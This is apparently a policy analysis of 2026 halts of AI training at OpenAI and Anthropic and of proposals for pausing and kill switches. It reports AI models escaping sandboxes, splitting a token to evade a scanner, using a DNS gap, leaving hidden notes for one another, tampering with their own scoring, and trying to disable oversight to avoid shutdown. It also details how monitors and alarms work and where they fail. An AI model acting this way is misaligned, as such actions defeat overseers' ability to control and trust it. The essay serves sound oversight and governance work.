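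The habits were therefore at most about three days old when staff acted. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so even an unnecessary rollback would have wasted only about three days' work. That made this halt easier to undo than most halts outside Toyota's assembly lines.

Before the April halt, Anthropic was creating training environments (the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns) faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which could teach a model to hide its real plans. The company froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them, but it does not describe pausing training.

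During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. It reinstated them only after repair, and staff had to certify each one before another training run could use it. In a related security effort that began the same month, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not given a cost for any of these measures.

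### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had meanwhile given a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. This one was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox so that it could post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later.

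OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) does not report how long it took anyone to notice. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other entrants in the same programming contest had already seen the model's method, and several used it in record-breaking entries.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity.

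That test is specific but not strong. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same thing twice, so some of the improvement could be chance. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running. OpenAI may have rated the command by its harmless result, which would be a poor guide to what another attempt would do.

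### The halt after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's next warning came much later than it should have. The company took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own models, and it had missed signs of trouble before that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's agents had spent months leaving notes for one another on a message board that staff did not know about. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers inside the labs now thought the problem was older and more widespread than they first believed.

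OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models in research computing clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 7 August it also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Much of that work was still paused on 18 August, with safety and alignment research due to resume first. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued.

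OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing needed just to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### What OpenAI knew when it restarted the large run

OpenAI restarted the held run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Ten days earlier, the company had said it would first use smaller runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. *Path to Astra* explains the restart only by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It gives no results from the smaller runs and no standard they had to meet.

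The results it does contain are for Astra, whereas the held run was for future versions. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether a model would break into them instead of solving the task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of tests, with the normal safeguards off. Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission for an action.

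OpenAI had good reason to be encouraged by these large improvements, but a later model trained for longer could behave differently. On 9 September the company added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI has also said that it began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 1 September it was using the model to work on a famous mathematical problem, with about 10,000 agents running at once. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that nobody could have known by then whether the model was aligned. The shared date suggests that the model came from the restarted run, though OpenAI's statement does not identify it. If the model did come from that run, OpenAI went from holding the run back to using the resulting model at scale in four days.

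### Anthropic's pauses after July

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. It reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), and found three cases in which models had reached real computer systems. An outside partner had wrongly left the test environment connected to the internet. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's monitoring had also missed the incidents, because for most evaluations Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

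The company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The tests resumed with stronger isolation, real-time monitoring and new rules for outside partners. By 31 August most of the training had resumed too, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives no cost for the pause but reports that Anthropic said it needed the time to install monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

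On 14 August, when some of these pauses were probably still in force, Anthropic argued publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. This could be consistent with the pauses, since Anthropic had paused only part of its training. But readers in mid-August would not have guessed from the argument that Anthropic had paused anything.

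### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most concrete change was a new procedure for alarms. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the fragments of text in which it reads and writes.
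2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of its actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams.
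5. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

OpenAI's own wording makes people responsible for the last step. If nobody answers the page, or the three teams are still arguing after 30 minutes, the published rule has no automatic mechanism to stop the run. Some press reports made the step sound automatic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called it "an automatic pause", and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alarm.

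The rule still makes halting the default. An engineer who pauses a run after half an hour of uncertainty is following instructions, which should protect her from much of the blame for a false alarm. But three teams share the duty to pause, and each may wait for another to act, whereas a reactor always has a licensed operator at the controls.

The two half-hours could also add up to an hour. If the Hugging Face attack lasted 48 hours, it averaged about 350 actions an hour, so a similar attack could involve hundreds more actions in that time even if staff followed the rule exactly.

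OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The company has not said what share of its total computing those models use. If they used a quarter, monitoring would add 5% overall. The Next Web reported that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass the cost on to customers. Unlike a pause, monitoring is a daily expense, even when nothing goes wrong.

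### The alarm of 20 September

About a month later, a real escape tested OpenAI's monitoring. On 20 September, an agent that was training to search for information inside a sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

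The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If this was a top-priority alert and nobody had shown it to be false, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

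Operators at the Salem reactor took about half a minute to act when their automatic system failed, but their signal was much clearer than the one OpenAI's reviewers had. The reviewers may have spent the time establishing what the agent was doing. But the rule is meant for that kind of uncertainty, and it calls for pausing the work before investigating.

On 25 September OpenAI announced a wider halt, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. ChatGPT and its paid service for software developers kept running. Accounts differ on the reason. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ties the halt to the escape on 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during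 the summer. Both events may have contributed.

Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again.

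Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is better evidence than OpenAI published for the August restart, because the agents had tried to defeat the new controls. Outside testers separately found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

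### Halts that need no decision

Anthropic's version has no half-hour of discussion. Its classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious, looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person, so stopping doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

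This is practical because the classifier stops only one attempt at a time, and Anthropic runs its evaluations many thousands of times, so a false alarm wastes little work. A false alarm under OpenAI's rule can halt an entire training run, which is much more expensive, so OpenAI has more reason to want a person to check the alarm first.

OpenAI also uses automatic stops where they cause little disruption. Its monitor can interrupt a single task, but what happens next depends on where the customer is using the model.

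| System | What stops | Does a person have to act? | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A training run or evaluation | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic's classifier | One action and the task it belongs to | No | Not specified |
| OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model | One session | No | The user can choose to continue |
| OpenAI's monitor in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool | One task | No | OpenAI may ask the user to review the action |
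| OpenAI's monitor for software developers | One conversation | No | No general way to resume it |

Letting the user continue limits the disruption from false alarms, but it gives restart authority to the person who most wants the task finished. The version for software developers avoids this problem, but it can still stop work too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

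A model may adapt to automatic halts during training, as traders may adapt to circuit breakers. If the model loses its reward when a halt ends the task, training may favour escapes that the classifier misses. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid creating that incentive.

### Alarms that reviewers dismissed

When an activity stops by default, people who are reluctant to halt it may be quick to call the alarm false. Anthropic found something like this in its checks on training environments. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the model kept learning from those environments for longer than it should have.

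Anthropic does not give the number of wrong dismissals or the reviewers' reasons, but the reviewers need not have been careless. If 95 flags in 100 are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses every flag will be right 95% of the time and still miss every real problem. Deadlines also encourage dismissal, since people waiting to use an environment want to hear that it is fine. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise. Reducing false alarms would probably help most, because reviewers would become less used to dismissing flags.

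An experiment suggests that these flaws matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. But the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, so it cannot show how much harm a few wrongly dismissed flags did. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to its July incidents.

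OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on the same kind of judgement. It sets a high standard by requiring staff to prove an alarm false "conclusively", but the people applying it will be tired of false alarms too. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continued because of a similar judgement. Regular checks on a sample of dismissed alarms, by someone with no stake in the run, would show whether staff are meeting the standard.

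### Willing to stop, but on their own terms

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she argues that a developer should give itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because it has to, rather than aim for a fixed delay. Both companies did tie their restarts to finishing particular work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

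The stronger complaint, that developers stop only after an incident, is mostly right about the summer and autumn. It doesn't fit February or April, when Anthropic acted on problems in its own training before they harmed anyone outside the company. The case of OpenAI's long-running model falls in between, because the model had escaped its sandbox but done little damage. Developers seem able to stop early when the problem is internal and the stop is easy to reverse.

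In all six cases, the developer chose what to stop, when to restart and how much to disclose. Anthropic first described its February and April halts on 31 August, after OpenAI had announced its own pause.

Outsiders also cannot tell much from six halts about how readily either company stops, because they cannot count the warnings, probably many, after which staff carried on. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of that activity presumably went on without anyone halting it, because nobody saw it or nobody thought it serious.

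The halts provide better evidence about competition. OpenAI paused for two weeks while Anthropic insisted that it had no need to, and still published Astra's system card on 3 September. Altman said that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI therefore kept its place in the race after a short pause, but no developer is known to have stopped most of its training for more than a few weeks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify internally.

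Of Adler's demands, verification is the hardest to meet with pauses like these. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks people could wrongly believe that its most advanced training was still stopped.

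## Which mechanisms could work at AI developers?

Methods from other industries could improve on the halts of 2026, but how much depends on what a developer is halting. Software can stop a single task, and the default halts used in factories and reactors suit training runs. A release needs someone with no stake in the launch who can refuse it. A company can do little alone to halt a whole line of research, because its rivals would carry on.

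### Four things a developer can halt

Stopping one agent's task meets nearly every condition that makes halts work elsewhere. The signal can be specific, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden address. Software can block the action before it takes effect, a false alarm usually wastes little work, and no rival gains from the halt. Developers also run so many tasks that they can measure how often alarms are false. The main risk is leaving work half done. An agent stopped midway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so a task that is not immediately dangerous should reach a natural stopping point first, as cars do on Toyota's line.

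A paused training run is in some ways safer than a shut-down reactor, which still needs cooling. The paused model is a file that does nothing until someone loads it, and staff can resume from it or go back to an earlier copy. But the signs that a run should be stopped are harder to read, because a model can develop bad behavior gradually. Halts are also rare, so staff get little practice unless the developer runs drills.

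Before a release, waiting keeps things as they are, though it costs revenue and may let a competitor launch first. Staff must usually decide based on ambiguous test results. After a release, customers may depend on the model, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back.

Halting a line of research meets almost none of the conditions. A developer that wanted to stop using AI to automate AI research, for example, would have to decide which of its staff's many everyday uses of coding agents counted. It would have no agreed test for resuming and no practice at stopping. Rivals would also gain more from this halt than from any other.

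### Matching the mechanism to the halt

| Mechanism | What it needs | One agent's task | A training run | A release | A line of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault promise | Staff who see the danger but fear blame | Not needed | Helps | Helps a little | Too weak |
| Duty to stop | A named person with practice | Too slow | Yes | Yes, for a safety officer or committee | Too big for one person |
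| Automatic halt | A clear signal and a cheap stop | Yes | For clear breaches only | No | No |
| Default halt | A test for carrying on | Yes | Yes | Yes, if safeguards exist | No test exists |
| Written criteria with independent waivers | Something measurable | Yes, in software | Yes, for restarting | Yes, but results are often unclear | Not yet |
| Judgement at the time | Fair, informed judges | Too slow | To stop, not to continue | To stop, not to continue | The main method now |
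| Halt across developers | Proof that all have stopped | Not needed | For long pauses | Sometimes | Probably essential |

Whether software should halt an entire training run depends on what share of its alarms are real. Suppose a six-hour pause costs $500,000 and an escape costs $50 million on average. If 5% of alarms are real, ignoring one costs $2.5 million on average, so the software should stop the run at every alarm. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, ignoring it costs $50,000 on average, and a person or a second detector should check first.

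Each pause lasts six hours, so four alarms a day would keep the run permanently paused, and staff might object to that. But if 5% of those alarms were real, the model would be escaping about once every five days, and the developer should not be running it anyway.

A default halt on releases is harder to defend. Launch teams don't launch when the evidence about lightning is unclear. If AI developers applied the same rule to unclear evidence about biological weapons, they might never release another leading model. A default halt therefore suits cases where adequate safeguards already exist. Without those safeguards, it becomes an indefinite ban, and a company under pressure will probably rewrite the rule.

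A no-fault promise is easy for a developer to make, but the airline evidence suggests that it will not be enough. A written duty to stop work protects an engineer better, which matters because the law gives little protection to someone who halts other people's work. Judgement is most useful when managers can use it to stop work but not to allow work that the rules would stop, as with the shuttle's weather rules.

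### One alarm, from signal to restart

Suppose a model in training tries to reach a computer outside its sandbox at 2:10 on a Sunday morning. A developer could combine the elements borrowed from other industries as follows.

1. Software blocks the attempt, ends that task and cuts off the run's access to outside tools. The rest of the training continues. This is an automatic halt, as on a stock exchange, but it stops only one segment, as at Toyota.
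2. The system pages one named engineer, and a named deputy if she does not answer within five minutes. Like a reactor operator, she can pause the whole run without permission, and must do so if she thinks it is unsafe.
3. At 2:25 software saves a copy of the model and pauses the run, unless the engineer and a safety researcher have both recorded why the alarm is false. This is Toyota's fixed position. Missing records count against continuing, as missing weather data does at a launch.
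4. If the run is still going at 2:30, other staff disconnect its computers by a separate route. The Salem reactor needed a second route to shut down, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.
5. The research lead explains in writing why the run can safely resume, as NASA's contractors had to certify their parts. A safety officer outside the lead's chain of command must agree. If the model reached another organisation's systems, an outside body must agree too.
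6. Any exception expires when the run ends, unlike the shuttle waivers that nobody reviewed for ten years.

Before a run begins, the developer should write down the test for restarting it after a halt. Staff would have to explain the alarm and show that the repaired controls block both the original attempt and variations on it. They should also try to break out of the repaired sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do something similar before cybersecurity evaluations, by having the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

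Such tests can't rule out rare escapes. If 300 independent escape attempts all fail, each attempt probably has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, since a 1% chance would have produced at least one escape about 95% of the time. But a training run may include hundreds of thousands of tasks, so even a much smaller chance could mean many escapes. The developer would still need its monitoring after the restart.

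The log should record the alarm, when each person responded, their reasons, what stopped, what the halt cost, the restart evidence, the signatures and any dissent. Independent reviewers could use this log to check dismissed alarms. Nobody should count halts against the staff who called them, as the nuclear industry feared would happen with the scram count. Drills every few months would give staff practice, since real alarms are too rare to provide enough.

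Idle computers are a large part of the cost of pausing, and developers can plan for that. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, passes on the advice that developers should line up other projects for those computers and avoid promising release dates.

The design suits sudden breaches better than slow changes. An alarm might not have sounded when Anthropic's model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, so someone also has to review runs on a schedule. The 15-minute limit is arbitrary, and a developer could instead base it on its records of how long staff take to identify a false alarm.

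### A model that may interfere

Unlike a reactor, an AI model might try to keep its operators from shutting it down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, on controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown.

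A model's own account of what it is doing may also be unreliable. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told the models that their environments were simulated. Its preliminary investigation suggests that when the models later saw evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it in a way that fit their original belief.

The monitor should run on machines that the model cannot change, and if it stops reporting, that should count as an alarm. The stop should act on the computers and the network instead of relying on the model to obey an instruction. A good result in a restart test is weaker evidence for a model than for a repaired valve. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that a deceptive model might recognise that it is being tested and "play along".

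### Models already in use

Developers that still control access to a released model can restrict it without shutting it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues list five possible responses: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly usage limit and then discovers that people are using the model for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. It restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and helps other essential users switch to a different system.

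A sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, as a badly flown go-around can be. A hospital that relies on a model needs a replacement before the developer switches the model off. Developers can make halts easier by providing for them in customers' contracts and agreeing on the replacement beforehand.

None of these mechanisms works for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can keep running a copy. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models largely unenforceable. The developer's only real chance to halt comes before publication, so it should demand stronger evidence of safety for an open release than for one it can withdraw.

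### Coordinated pausing

Developers worry that a lone pause hands the lead to a less careful rival. Alaga and Schuett propose that one developer's discovery should pause the others as well:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
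3. The other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates the capability and adds safeguards, probably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes only when it meets a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

The proposal has four versions. In the weakest, only public pressure holds developers to the pause, and each decides for itself when to restart. In the second, developers sign a contract and decide together when to restart. In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, and no developer resumes without its permission. In the fourth, the law requires the pause and a regulator decides when it ends. Alaga and Schuett think the third offers the best balance of safety and practicality for now, but they want legal requirements eventually.

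Something like steps 2 and 3 happened informally in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic was responding to incidents of its own, and neither company was obliged to wait for the other.

The scheme gives developers new ways to cheat. A leading developer could trigger a pause to hold rivals back, or a trailing one could do so to catch up. Companies could train models to pass the tests without making them safer. They could also keep improving their methods on small models, then advance suddenly when the pause ended. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on research during the pause. They don't specify which models count as "similar" or what result counts as a failure, probably the two points developers would dispute most.

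Competition law is another obstacle. European law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and America's Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. A promise among rivals not to build or sell new models could be treated as either, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could reduce the risk by making separate commitments, or by having an auditor relay test results so they never discuss pausing with each other. A legal requirement would be safer, because developers would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal.

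### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

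The seniority of some signatories is more striking than the total number. By one count, about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation had signed the letter, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google. Signing was also much easier than pausing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, said the letter played down the danger, and he doubted that security measures could contain a self-improving system. Mowshowitz thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

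On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a global pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 31 August it said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". It distinguished coordinated pacing from a single company putting safety before speed.

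Anthropic's lobbying has made some people doubt how much it wants outside control. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

China is the hardest part of any wider agreement. By July 2026 Axios was reporting that American developers and policymakers feared losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models were catching up. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that fears of Chinese companies catching up were overblown, partly because those companies had less reason to build leading models, but that argument is much weaker now. A short pause might still do little harm, but a long one would need China to take part and some way to check that every country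 had stopped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two proposals in Congress would let the American government order a halt. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers companies that sell access to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year.

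A bill introduced by Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. Lieu argues that procedures should be set before an emergency.

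A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. One that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine should deter it far more than the FAA's penalties deter SpaceX.

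The bill is weaker on the kind of incident that prompted it. Lieu's office says it addresses the Hugging Face attack, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means staging attacks to find flaws). The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the model escaped, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The bill also sets no standard for lifting an order.

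As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it lapses, he will be better placed to revive it because he joins the Democratic leadership of the new House in January.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would reach further into the companies. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November that includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed, but the sponsors had not introduced the bill by early December.

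Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The tests would cover unreleased models like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Of these mechanisms, only this one could halt a line of research at every American developer at once.

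The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. By then, developers may already have automated the research that the government would be trying to limit.

### Who should decide on a restart?

There is a strong case for letting an outsider decide when a halt ends. Pressure to restart grows as the costs mount, and a manager who can lift a halt he imposed may do so repeatedly, as Lawrence Mulloy did at NASA before Challenger. Campaign groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies kept their safety commitments. If the company alone decides when a halt ends, outsiders cannot tell whether work resumed because the system was fixed or because managers were impatient.

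But outside control could also make companies slower to stop. If waiting for a regulator made a halt ten times as expensive, the organisation's threshold for stopping in the earlier calculation would rise from 2% to 20%. American nuclear plants largely avoid this problem because they don't need the regulator's permission to restart after an ordinary scram. An AI developer could likewise restart on its own after a false alarm or a contained fault, and need outside permission only if a model had reached other people's systems or interfered with its monitoring.

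The other objection is that outsiders know too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The check would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. A regulator that cannot judge the evidence will either approve whatever the company submits or delay safe work for months.

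Much of this ignorance comes from lack of access. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring once the company let them look. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Some outside review is coming anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and the European Union gained powers in August to inspect models and restrict their sale, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

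An outsider could also start by checking whether the developer had passed the restart test written before the run began. This is easier than judging whether a model is safe, and it requires access to records and results but less expertise than designing the test. In August, such a check would have forced OpenAI to set out a standard for restarting its largest run. A developer could still write an easy test, so the outsider would need to approve it before the run starts, when asking for a harder one would not leave the run idle.
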